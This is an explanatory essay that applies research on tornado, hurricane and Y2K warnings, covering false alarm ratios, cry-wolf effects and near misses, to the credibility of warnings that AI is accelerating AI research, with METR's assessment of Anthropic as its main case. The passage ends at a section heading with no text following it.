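# False alarms, missed warnings and the credibility of AI acceleration warnings

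## What counts as a false alarm, a missed warning and a premature warning

An acceleration warning is a statement to a government or the public that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up AI research enough to call for action. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next systems, and researchers inside and outside those companies worry that progress could become too fast for anyone to oversee. The best evidence on whether this is happening is inside the companies, and most of it is confidential. The holder of such evidence, which may be a person or an organization, must decide whether to warn an audience that cannot check it. If the warning turns out wrong, the audience may not trust a second one, but silence may leave a government with no time to prepare. Forecasters of tornadoes, hurricanes and floods have faced a similar choice for decades, and most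 of the vocabulary comes from them.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was in the holder's position in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Outside readers have only the conclusions and a description of what is missing, so how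 far to believe the conclusions depends largely on METR's credibility, meaning the weight an audience gives to a source's next warning.

### Acceleration and recursive self-improvement

AI research and development (R&D) acceleration is the factor by which AI progress is faster than it would be without AI's help in the research. A factor of 1 means the help makes no difference, and a factor of 2 means one year brings as much progress as two years would have without it. Automation, by contrast, is the share of the R&D work that AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. It treats automation as a matter of degree, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. A company can automate much of the work but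 accelerate only a little, because the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Anthropic met this problem when its staff could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, a point the company said it had not reached. In the looser sense, it is already happening wherever a coding model helps to train the next coding model. Someone who announces that "recursive self-improvement has begun" may therefore be right only in the loose sense. Acceleration also does not have to be recursive. A tool that never improved could still double the pace of research, but the speedup would stay at a factor of 2. People worry that recursive self-improvement might make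 that factor keep rising, though Chan and colleagues note that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen the effect.

### The four outcomes

In the simplest case, a forecaster either warns of an event or does not, and the event either happens or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by the event. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen in the place and period named. A missed warning occurs when an event happens without a warning, although someone could have given one. Correct silence is no warning and no event.

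The words "could have given" make the definition of a missed warning narrower than the usual one in weather statistics, where any event without a warning counts as a miss. This matters for AI because a holder who has seen nothing can't have missed a warning, so an outsider has to find out what the holder knew before accusing them of missing one.

Forecasters count these outcomes over many occasions. The invented figures below are for a forecaster who decides on each of 1,000 days whether to issue a storm warning for one region.

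| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 (hits) | 36 (false alarms) | 45 |
| No warning | 1 (missed warning) | 954 (correct silences) | 955 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, here 36 out of 45, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful occasions on which the forecaster warns anyway, here 36 out of 990 quiet days, or 3.6%. Both figures are accurate, so a critic can cite the first and a defender the second.

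The gap between the two figures comes mostly from the base rate, which is how often the event happens. If the same forecaster worked in a place where storms came on 500 days out of 1,000, and she still caught 90% of storms and warned on 3.6% of quiet days, she would have 450 hits and 18 false alarms. Her false alarm ratio would fall from 80% to about 4% with no change in her skill. When an event is rare, even a good forecaster will be wrong most times she warns, so a high false alarm ratio on its own is poor evidence of carelessness.

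Correct silences are easy to achieve. A forecaster who never warned of anything would be right on 990 of the 1,000 days in the table. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, similarly notes in its guide to checking forecasts that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is of high quality but almost no use.

Specialists mix up the two measures too. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), Barnes and colleagues corrected their own earlier article, which used "rate" to mean "ratio" and swapped the table's labels for forecast and observed event. They also checked the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They recommend stating the calculation every time, and perhaps calling the ratio the "probability of false alarm" and the rate the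 "probability of false detection".

Outsiders see only the top row of the table, the public warnings. From these they can estimate a false alarm ratio, but not the false alarm rate, because for that they would need to count the periods in which the AI holder examined the evidence and rightly stayed silent. The records of those periods are confidential, and so is the proof that a holder could have warned, which makes missed warnings hard to count too.

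### Cases that fit the table badly

*False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), the article that Barnes and colleagues had to correct, proposed a model of warning accuracy that goes beyond the four boxes by including the close call, a hazard that strikes nearby or in weaker form than the forecaster warned of. If a tornado touches down ten miles outside the warned area, a strict count gives one false alarm, but residents who can see the damage from the road may well think the forecaster was right. Mackie's briefing note on warnings, *False Alarms and Near Misses*, reports that people differ widely in what they consider a false alarm and that they confuse false alarms with near misses. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Mackie uses "near miss" to mean an event without a warning that could have done harm but did not, which is different from a close call.

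An acceleration warning could easily prove hard to classify. Suppose a holder warns that one company's pace of progress will double, but it rises by 60%, or a rival company's pace doubles instead. Whether the warning was a false alarm depends on why doubling mattered. A rise of 60% bears out much of the warning if the danger grows smoothly with speed, but much less if the holder had argued that oversight would work until the pace doubled and then fail.

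A harder case is a disaster that does not happen because people heeded the warning. The usual example is the Year 2000 computer bug. Older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900, and people feared failures in banks, hospitals and power grids on January 1, 2000. Programmers had worked on repairs for years, governments had spent billions, and an International Y2K Cooperation Center under the United Nations had tracked each country's readiness. Little went wrong, and people disagree about what would have happened without the repairs. Skeptics point to countries that spent little and also had little trouble. The usual reply is that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from software that suppliers had repaired for everyone. Both sides probably have a point, since the fault was real and some of the spending was unnecessary.

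The Year 2000 warning was conditional. It said that systems would fail unless somebody repaired them, and somebody did, so a quiet New Year's Day is no evidence against it. But the same defense is available for any failed warning that people acted on, so it needs independent support. The Year 2000 warning had some, because a programmer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and see whether it failed. Nobody can run that test on an AI company. Suppose a government responded to an acceleration warning by restricting the computing power that companies use for research, and progress then continued at its old pace. The people who gave the warning would say the restriction had worked, critics would say there had never been anything to prevent, and neither side could rerun the year without the restriction to find out.

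A warning of a 10% chance is not false just because the event doesn't happen, since a 10% chance should come to nothing nine times in ten. Mackie compares a properly made warning to fire insurance: a house that does not burn down doesn't show that the owner was wrong to insure it. That is correct, but insurers cover many thousands of houses and can find out whether they had the odds right, which a holder with one warning cannot do. Even with ten independent warnings that each correctly give a 10% chance, the chance that none comes true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It would take 29 such warnings for that chance to drop below 5%, and no one is going to issue that many independent warnings about AI acceleration.

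How much an observer can learn from a single non-event depends on the probability that the holder stated. Suppose the holder says 90%. The event will fail to happen 10% of the time if that figure is accurate and 50% of the time if the evidence supports only 50%, so a non-event is five times as likely if the holder exaggerated. If the holder says 10%, a non-event is 90% likely if that figure is accurate and 99% likely if the true probability is 1%, so the observer learns almost nothing. Low probabilities may be the honest thing to report, but they leave the audience almost no way to catch a holder who reports them carelessly.

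A warning can also be right but years too early. Suppose a holder warns in 2026 that the pace of AI progress will double by the end of 2027, and it doubles in 2029. By the definition above, that warning is a false alarm. If the holder is then too embarrassed to warn again, the wrong date also leads to a missed warning in 2029. But the holder understood something that most people did not, so it seems wrong to group this warning with warnings of things that never happen. "Premature warning" is a better name. The harm done by the early date depends on how people responded. Inspectors whom a government trained in 2027 would still know their work in 2029, but a one-year pause in development would be over.

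A warning is also premature if the holder gives it before the evidence supports it, even if events later prove it right. The table counts a lucky guess as a hit, so anyone deciding whether to trust the holder next time has to look at the reasons behind the warning.

A warning with no date, such as "AI will at some point speed up its own development beyond our control", can never become a false alarm, because the event could always still happen. People who give such warnings may have no idea of the date, and it is fair for them not to invent one. They can still express their uncertainty in numbers, for instance 20% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030. Those numbers commit them to something and are more useful than "at some point" to a government drawing up a budget.

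### Why acceleration fits a yes-or-no scheme badly

Storm forecasts can be sorted into correct warnings, false alarms and missed warnings because a storm either reaches the region or does not, and everyone there can tell. AI acceleration has no such clear-cut outcome, and not everyone can tell whether it is happening.

Acceleration is a matter of degree, and people confuse the several quantities that can accelerate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as double the earlier rate of progress. In the policy's example, companies in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power to train their models and, through better algorithms, get 3 times as much out of each unit of it, for a 9-fold gain. Doubled progress means making two normal years' gains in one year, which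 is 9 times 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still grows only 3-fold that year, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3). In that case, doubling overall progress requires tripling progress in algorithms, the part that researchers work on.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the conversion a step further. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two inputs matter about equally, she reasons, the speed-up in researchers' labor has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which turns a factor of 2 to 3 into a factor of 4 to 9. She acknowledges that the square depends on a very simple model. Still, it means that a company could truthfully say on the same day that AI had doubled its progress and made its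 researchers nine times as productive. A newspaper story that compared the second figure with someone else's first would be wrong.

Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own threshold. An early version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubled progress in what AI can do or doubled productivity of researchers. It chose the first meaning. In July it revised the text again to say that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other causes slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. The definition given earlier still counts this as acceleration, because it compares the actual pace with the pace without AI's help, not with last year's pace. In its note on the July change, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven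 difficult to operationalize".

Acceleration also has no agreed moment of onset, whereas observers can time a tornado's touchdown to the minute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, judged that same week that the company was already past it. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress than on anything it had observed in current models.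 The policy allows this because it applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling. If a holder had warned in August that Anthropic was about to meet the threshold, that warning would have been late, just in time, or about something that had still not happened in November, depending on whose date one accepts.

A long lead-up can also cause missed warnings, because someone who waits for the dramatic case may pass over earlier acceleration that warranted one. In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before the end point the company was watching for.

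Outsiders may never see the event. They can measure what new models do, but as *When AI builds itself* points out, public tests cannot reveal how much AI contributed to building them. Even people with access cannot observe the same company in the same year without AI. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treated the test results, so the same data could make a warning of doubled progress look like a false alarm or a hit. The cause is also in dispute. METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and part of the gain then comes from that purchase. Whether to credit that part to AI, which prompted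 the purchase, is partly a question of definition, so two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether a warning had come true.

### What a warning has to state

A warning of acceleration can be judged false only if it names a quantity, a size, a date and a probability. An invented example is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 Company A will make as much progress in one year, on a stated index of what its models can do, as it made in its fastest two years before AI contributed much to its research." If the forecaster thinks a government might intervene, the warning should also say "unless new rules restrict the research". People could then argue, as they did over the Year 2000 bug, about whether the warning was wrong or the response to it prevented the problem only if such rules were introduced.

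If the forecaster doesn't specify the size of the speed-up, any speed-up at all would confirm the warning. Without a stated probability, listeners have to guess whether the forecaster meant "likely" or merely "possible", and friends and critics will guess differently once the date has passed. The forecaster should also choose the index beforehand, because someone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that fits the warning. If the warning also covers the cause of the speed-up, the forecaster needs to explain how anyone will separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power.

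The public can't check even a warning this precise. Somebody with access to Company A's data has to check it, and listeners have to trust that person or body as well as the holder. A holder who cannot publish the evidence can still name in advance who will look at it when the date comes.

A warning that fails such a test was false, but giving it was not necessarily a mistake. CAWCR notes that forecasters may be justified in deliberately forecasting a rare event too often if missing it would be very costly, and gives fog at airports as an example. An airline that carries extra fuel on a morning that stays clear has paid for a false alarm, but it may be willing to do so again.

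## The cry-wolf effect in tornado warnings and laboratory experiments

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in belief or response caused by earlier false alarms from the same source. It is named after the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable, who shouts about a wolf so many times that nobody comes when a real one arrives. The boy was lying, but a forecaster who warns of a tornado that never appears has usually made a reasonable judgment from imperfect radar. After forty years of testing, researchers still disagree about whether people respond to these honest mistakes as the villagers responded to the boy's lies.

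Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, provided the experimental basis for the cry-wolf effect. In the work behind his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), he threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then canceled it. Each false alarm made people trust the warnings less, according to the science magazine Nautilus. One experiment used three successive warnings, A, B and C, and gave people three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. False alarms reduced both people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves, and Breznitz suspected that the timing of the decision was key to how the two were connected. If people outside the laboratory also decide at the first sign of danger, a more urgent warning later may do little to persuade those who dismissed the first.

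Breznitz showed that the cry-wolf effect exists, but his volunteers had almost nothing to go on except the warnings of a shock. Someone who hears a tornado siren can also check the sky, the television and the street, so researchers had to study real disasters to find out how much the effect matters outside a laboratory.

### Deaths, shelter and trust

About three in four US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false alarms, and the ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes kill and injure more people where the local false alarm ratio is higher, allowing for the tornadoes' strength, how often they occur and lead time (the time between a warning and the event). A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio,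 roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The pattern held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

An agency that warns more readily catches more tornadoes but also gives more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that the two effects on casualties roughly cancel, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives by raising or lowering its threshold for warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters nevertheless raised the threshold, with no change in their skill, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in cutting false alarms, although his own estimate implies little net gain if more tornadoes are missed as a result.

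Casualty figures do not show who ignored a siren. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done. They telephoned households in the affected county within about a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed 804 people in all. They then compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years. Converted into odds, their results mean that for each 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds that a person had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower. If 70% of people choosing between those two would otherwise have sheltered, about 59% would do so at a ratio 10 points higher.

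Few people knew their county's false alarm ratio. Most of the counties had ratios above 50%, yet 65% of the people interviewed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). This is not very surprising, since the Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false. After adjusting for other factors, the study found that a county's actual ratio did not predict the ratio people perceived, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether they took cover. However, people who trusted their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms.

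Interviewees disagreed about what "false alarm" meant. Asked to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning that the weather did not bear out. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and some of them thought that forecasters had lied.

Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the Weather Service, and that lower trust went with a weaker intention to respond to future tornadoes, according to the summary in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The study measured intentions to respond to hypothetical tornadoes, and people may act differently in real ones. Still, the finding about missed tornadoes suggests that staying silent to protect one's credibility can also damage it.

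Lim and colleagues' results are evidence against the cry-wolf effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, the region where most US tornado deaths occur, and matched people's zip codes to five years of warning records. The average participant lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false, but estimated 39%. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would also be more critical of them. When a warning proved false, relief and gratitude rose more than other feelings, and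 anger hardly changed.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because some studies count deaths and others use surveys. Deaths are hard to misreport, but they don't show what the victims did beforehand. Researchers can ask about behavior in a survey, but the answers depend on memory and candor, and they exclude anyone the tornado killed.

That does not explain why the two surveys' results differ, because their questions were nearly the same. Trainor and colleagues' figures imply that a 10-point increase in the false alarm ratio lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys allow for a drop of at most about 6%. Taken at face value, the later surveys are therefore evidence against an effect as large as the earlier study found.

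Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in only 17 counties, so their comparison rests on 17 false alarm ratios. What those counties had just experienced ranged from a violent tornado to nothing, and the analysis did not control for the strength of the storm. People who could see a violent tornado coming had good reason to shelter, whatever their county's false alarm ratio. With so few counties, a chance link between that ratio and the severity of the storm could produce much of the result. The response rate was also only 11%, and the researchers urge "significant caution" about the finding.

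Lim and colleagues covered far more counties but had trouble measuring their false alarm ratios. About 30% of their participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Some of those counties must have reached 100% by chance. The average participant's county had only about 13 warnings, and a county with five warnings, each with the usual 75% chance of being false, would have all five turn out false about one time in four. Such noisy ratios make a real effect look smaller than it is, so the two surveys may conflict less than their margins of error suggest.

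Simmons and Sutter measured deaths but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in ways that increase deaths. The Southeast, for example, has many brief tornadoes, which give forecasters little information, and many mobile homes, which offer poor protection. A region like this could have more false alarms and more deaths even if nobody there had ever ignored a warning. Researchers can adjust for these differences only to the extent that they have been measured, and they cannot randomly assign false alarms to counties.

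Perceived false alarm ratios are even harder to interpret, because perception and behavior can each influence the other. Someone who takes shelter at every warning has more chances to notice that no tornado came, which may be why Lim and colleagues found that people who acted more also perceived more false alarms. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) surveyed undergraduates in Nebraska and found the opposite, that those who perceived a higher ratio were less likely to seek shelter. Trainor and colleagues found no link. These conflicting results do not support much of a conclusion about how people's impressions of a warner's record affect what they do.

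In 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely and accurate warnings. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, repeated the argument that constant sirens had trained residents not to act. That may be true, but a single disaster cannot establish it, because nobody knows what the same people would have done if the sirens had sounded less often.

### An experiment with icy roads

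In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Each night the student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, usually with advice from a computer program, and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting cost nothing unless the roads froze, which brought a $5,000 penalty. Because salting cost a fifth of the penalty, it saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

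LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the fullest account of the experiment and analyzes data from 354 students. The researchers made the program more or less cautious by changing how high the chance of freezing had to be before it advised salting the roads. Some students saw only the forecast and the advice, and others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

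| Program advised salt at a freezing chance of | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Average nightly cost, advice only | Average nightly cost, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
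| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs in the table are based on the chance of freezing each night rather than on whether the roads froze, so they measure the quality of the decisions without the effect of luck. A student who always followed the 20% program would have had an average cost of $920, compared with $1,084 for students who had no advice.

The cry-wolf effect appears in the upper rows. Students made their worst decisions when 68% of the advice to salt was false, and did better as that share fell to 60%. With the two groups of students combined, the improvement was worth about $44 a night, a moderate effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations among students. When the program advised salting so rarely that it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, decisions did not improve further and were slightly worse on average.

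Students gave their highest trust ratings, on average, to the program that raised the fewest false alarms, but their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of students who had never seen that advice. The advice was poor, so they were right not to follow it. A warner who raises fewer false alarms may therefore be trusted more without improving anyone's decisions.

LeClerc and Joslyn compared two remedies, warning less often and stating the probability. Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the percentage to the 20% program cut the students' average cost from $1,050 to $991, almost halfway to the $920 they could have achieved. Compliance also rose, and trust rose slightly.

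But stating the probability had a drawback. In earlier versions of the task, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the percentage salted less often than students who saw only the temperature, even though salting was the right choice. LeClerc suggests that a low number may discourage people from guarding against something unlikely but costly. In one of those versions, a program gave students advice without percentages. Almost 60% of its advice to salt was false, and students abandoned the advice after three nights on average.

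Even the least alarmist program in the main experiment was wrong more often than right, so the results do not show what happens when false alarms are rare. Because a higher threshold always brings more missed freezes, the students were also reacting to both kinds of error at once. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) separated the two in an online experiment described by Nautilus. Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against an extreme one. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had been warned, because they had stopped believing forecasts of a safe season.

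### How strong the effect is, and when it appears

The evidence that people are less likely to act on warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio is too weak to treat the effect as established, as *False Alarms and Near Misses* does. Controlled experiments do find a cry-wolf effect, and it was moderate in the salting task. Outside the laboratory, Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures suggest an effect large enough to cause deaths, but surveys of behavior contradict each other. Trainor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods and found that most of it reported no effect. Evacuation studies, discussed next, make up a large part of that work. In the surveys, demographics and false alarm ratios together explained less than 20% of the variation in whether people protected themselves.

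The effect appears most clearly when one person receives many warnings from one source, learns what happened after each, and gives something up with every response. This was true of Breznitz's volunteers and the students in the salting experiment. A household that hears two or three tornado warnings a year and spends twenty minutes in a hallway each time does not track false alarms so closely, and may not mind much when no tornado comes.

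### Does any of this apply to acceleration warnings?

Tornado warnings are common enough in much of the United States for a false alarm ratio to be meaningful. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under them between 1996 and 2004. But a holder may give only one acceleration warning in a career, which would make her false alarm ratio either 0% or 100%. The tornado studies compare places with many false alarms to places with somewhat fewer, so they provide little evidence about how much credibility a source with no record loses after a single false alarm.

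The nearest case to a single dramatic failure is probably the false alert in January 2018 that told people in Hawaii a ballistic missile was on its way. The authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey reported by Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Lim, who worked on the southeastern surveys, told the magazine that how people respond to tornado alarms where tornadoes are familiar may be a poor guide to how they would respond to something unprecedented, such as a dam failure.

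In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the warning siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed over four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though the director of the senior center said the experience had left her staff better prepared. An important similarity to the AI case is that the disaster has never happened, so no true alarm has reminded people why the siren is there. By contrast, about a quarter of tornado warnings come true. But Carnation's alarms came from faulty equipment and careless work, and a holder who misjudges ambiguous evidence has made a different kind of mistake. People might forgive that mistake more easily. However,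 35% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought of false alarms as warnings without just cause, which suggests that many would not see the difference.

People can also check a tornado warning quickly, usually by looking outside, whereas an acceleration warning may stay in dispute for years. In the salting experiment, every student saw the temperature the roads had reached. Without such a reading, a warner will lose credibility when the audience decides that a warning was false, which may happen well before there is enough evidence to tell. Trainor and colleagues found that trust predicted how many false alarms people thought they had heard, while the actual record did not. If the same is true of AI, people who already distrust a warner will count more of her warnings as false, and an accurate record may not protect her credibility. This is a guess based on one survey about the weather,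 and perceived false alarms could instead cause the distrust.

The audiences also differ. Households decide for themselves whether to shelter, which takes little time or effort. An acceleration warning calls for a government to act on behalf of everyone, possibly at great expense and against opposition from the companies concerned. Officials have staff who can examine why a warning failed, which might make them more forgiving than households, but they also have opponents who will bring up the failure. None of these studies tested officials, so Lim and colleagues' advice that an unsure forecaster should issue the warning needs further evidence before it can be applied to AI.

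Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' finding about missed events may apply better to AI, since it concerns reassurance as much as warning. Suppose a company says for a year that AI is not speeding up its research much, and the public then learns that it was. People would have reason to discount the company's next reassurance, even if it were true. A holder who stays silent to protect her credibility runs a similar risk if people later learn what she knew.

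Stating a probability is the remedy with the best experimental support, but the students in the salting task had 60 nights to learn what a 30% chance looks like. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short piece from an online forum, imagines villagers without that practice. They run out, see no wolf, and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong and that he is an alarmist. A government that receives its first acceleration warning will have had similarly little practice.

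## Hurricane evacuations and the price of waiting for a better forecast

Evacuating for a hurricane is much more of a burden than sheltering from a tornado. A household may lose several days' wages, pay for a motel and spend hours in traffic, only for the storm to hit somewhere else. Officials have to order evacuations a day or more ahead, when nobody knows exactly where the storm will come ashore, so unnecessary evacuations are common. If false alarms make people less willing to heed warnings anywhere, they should do so on coasts where hurricanes are common.

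### Bertha and Fran

In the summer of 1996, Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran headed for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost the same evacuation of the whole coast for each, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a survey that Dow and fellow geographer Susan Cutter carried out less than two weeks after Fran. Their team interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of grocery and discount stores, for five to ten minutes each.

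Of these residents, 42% left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. About 76% made the same choice both times. If the three percentages describe the same people, about 21% must have stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, and only about 3% must have left for Bertha but stayed for Fran. The cry-wolf effect predicts the latter behavior, which roughly one in fourteen of those who left for Bertha showed.

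No single reason dominated among people who left. The governor's order and media reports mattered about equally, and many people mentioned children, pets, work or vacation plans. Those who stayed mostly thought that a direct hit was unlikely or that their house was safe. When asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 48% said it depended, 21% said no and the rest said yes. Only a few of those who said no blamed earlier false alarms, and 81% of them had not left for either storm, so the false alarms can't have changed their behavior much. Dow and Cutter concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role.

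That conclusion goes a little beyond what the survey can support. Fran was stronger than Bertha, and everyone on that coast had been through Bertha, so there was no comparison group. Perhaps 70% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened. The shoppers were also recalling a decision about Bertha from roughly two months before, and they already knew that both storms had missed. The survey left out anyone who had evacuated for Fran and not yet come home. Still, it would have detected an effect large enough to keep nearly everyone home for Fran, and it found no such effect.

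The survey reflected worse on officials' credibility than on people's willingness to evacuate. Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. Dow describes this as a significant loss of credibility, but the survey had no measurement from before Bertha, so trust in officials may already have been low. Either way, people who doubted the governor could get the storm's track and strength from television and decide for themselves. People who doubt an acceleration warning have no similar source, because most of the evidence is confidential. Losing credibility could therefore do more damage to the next warning from a holder of that evidence than it did to the governor's.

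### Mistaking luck for safety

People can also keep trusting the forecasters but come to underestimate the danger of hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested this with invented storms in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. They define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, through luck, did not. Mackie uses the term differently.

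In their first experiment, about 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk decided whether to buy flood insurance for a home they had just bought in a hurricane-prone area. ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), a summary from an association of security professionals, describes three groups. One heard nothing about the past, another heard of a near miss the year before, and the third heard of near misses in each of the last three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance, including those with an interest in risk.

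They were not obviously wrong. A house that has come through three bad seasons may be better built or on higher ground than most, and a buyer who knows little else can reasonably count its survival in its favor. The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers varied the stated probability of damage and asked about evacuating. People who had heard of a near miss were still less willing to leave.

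How people interpret a near miss seems to depend on whether they can see any harm. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that hearing about a harmless near miss made people more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves than hearing nothing or hearing about one with obvious harm. Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that near misses change people's sense of how bad the consequences would be more than their estimate of how likely the event is.

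This may explain why Dow and Cutter found so little. Bertha caused some wind damage in South Carolina and worse in North Carolina, so residents had a fair idea of what they had escaped. The experiments had proper comparison groups but didn't involve real evacuations, while the survey asked about real decisions but had no comparison group. The near-miss effect is therefore fairly well supported as a habit of judgment, but its effect on real evacuations is unknown.

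Distrusting the source and misjudging the hazard call for different remedies. Suppose two neighbors both stay home for a third storm. One thinks the governor exaggerates, and would leave if a forecaster she trusted told her to. The other believes the forecast but thinks his house will stand. A better record of accuracy might persuade the first neighbor but not the second, who needs to hear what such winds do to houses like his. Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, adds exhaustion as a third possible reason for staying, since carrying out an evacuation plan is tiring even when it works.

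The second neighbor's mistake could be the more serious one for AI. If a year passes without visible harm after Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold, officials may fully believe the next report of acceleration and still see no reason to act on it. They might be right, since the absence of harm is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. But they could also have been lucky, and unlike people spared by a hurricane, they can't look at a neighboring coast to see what would otherwise have happened.

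### What recent storms add

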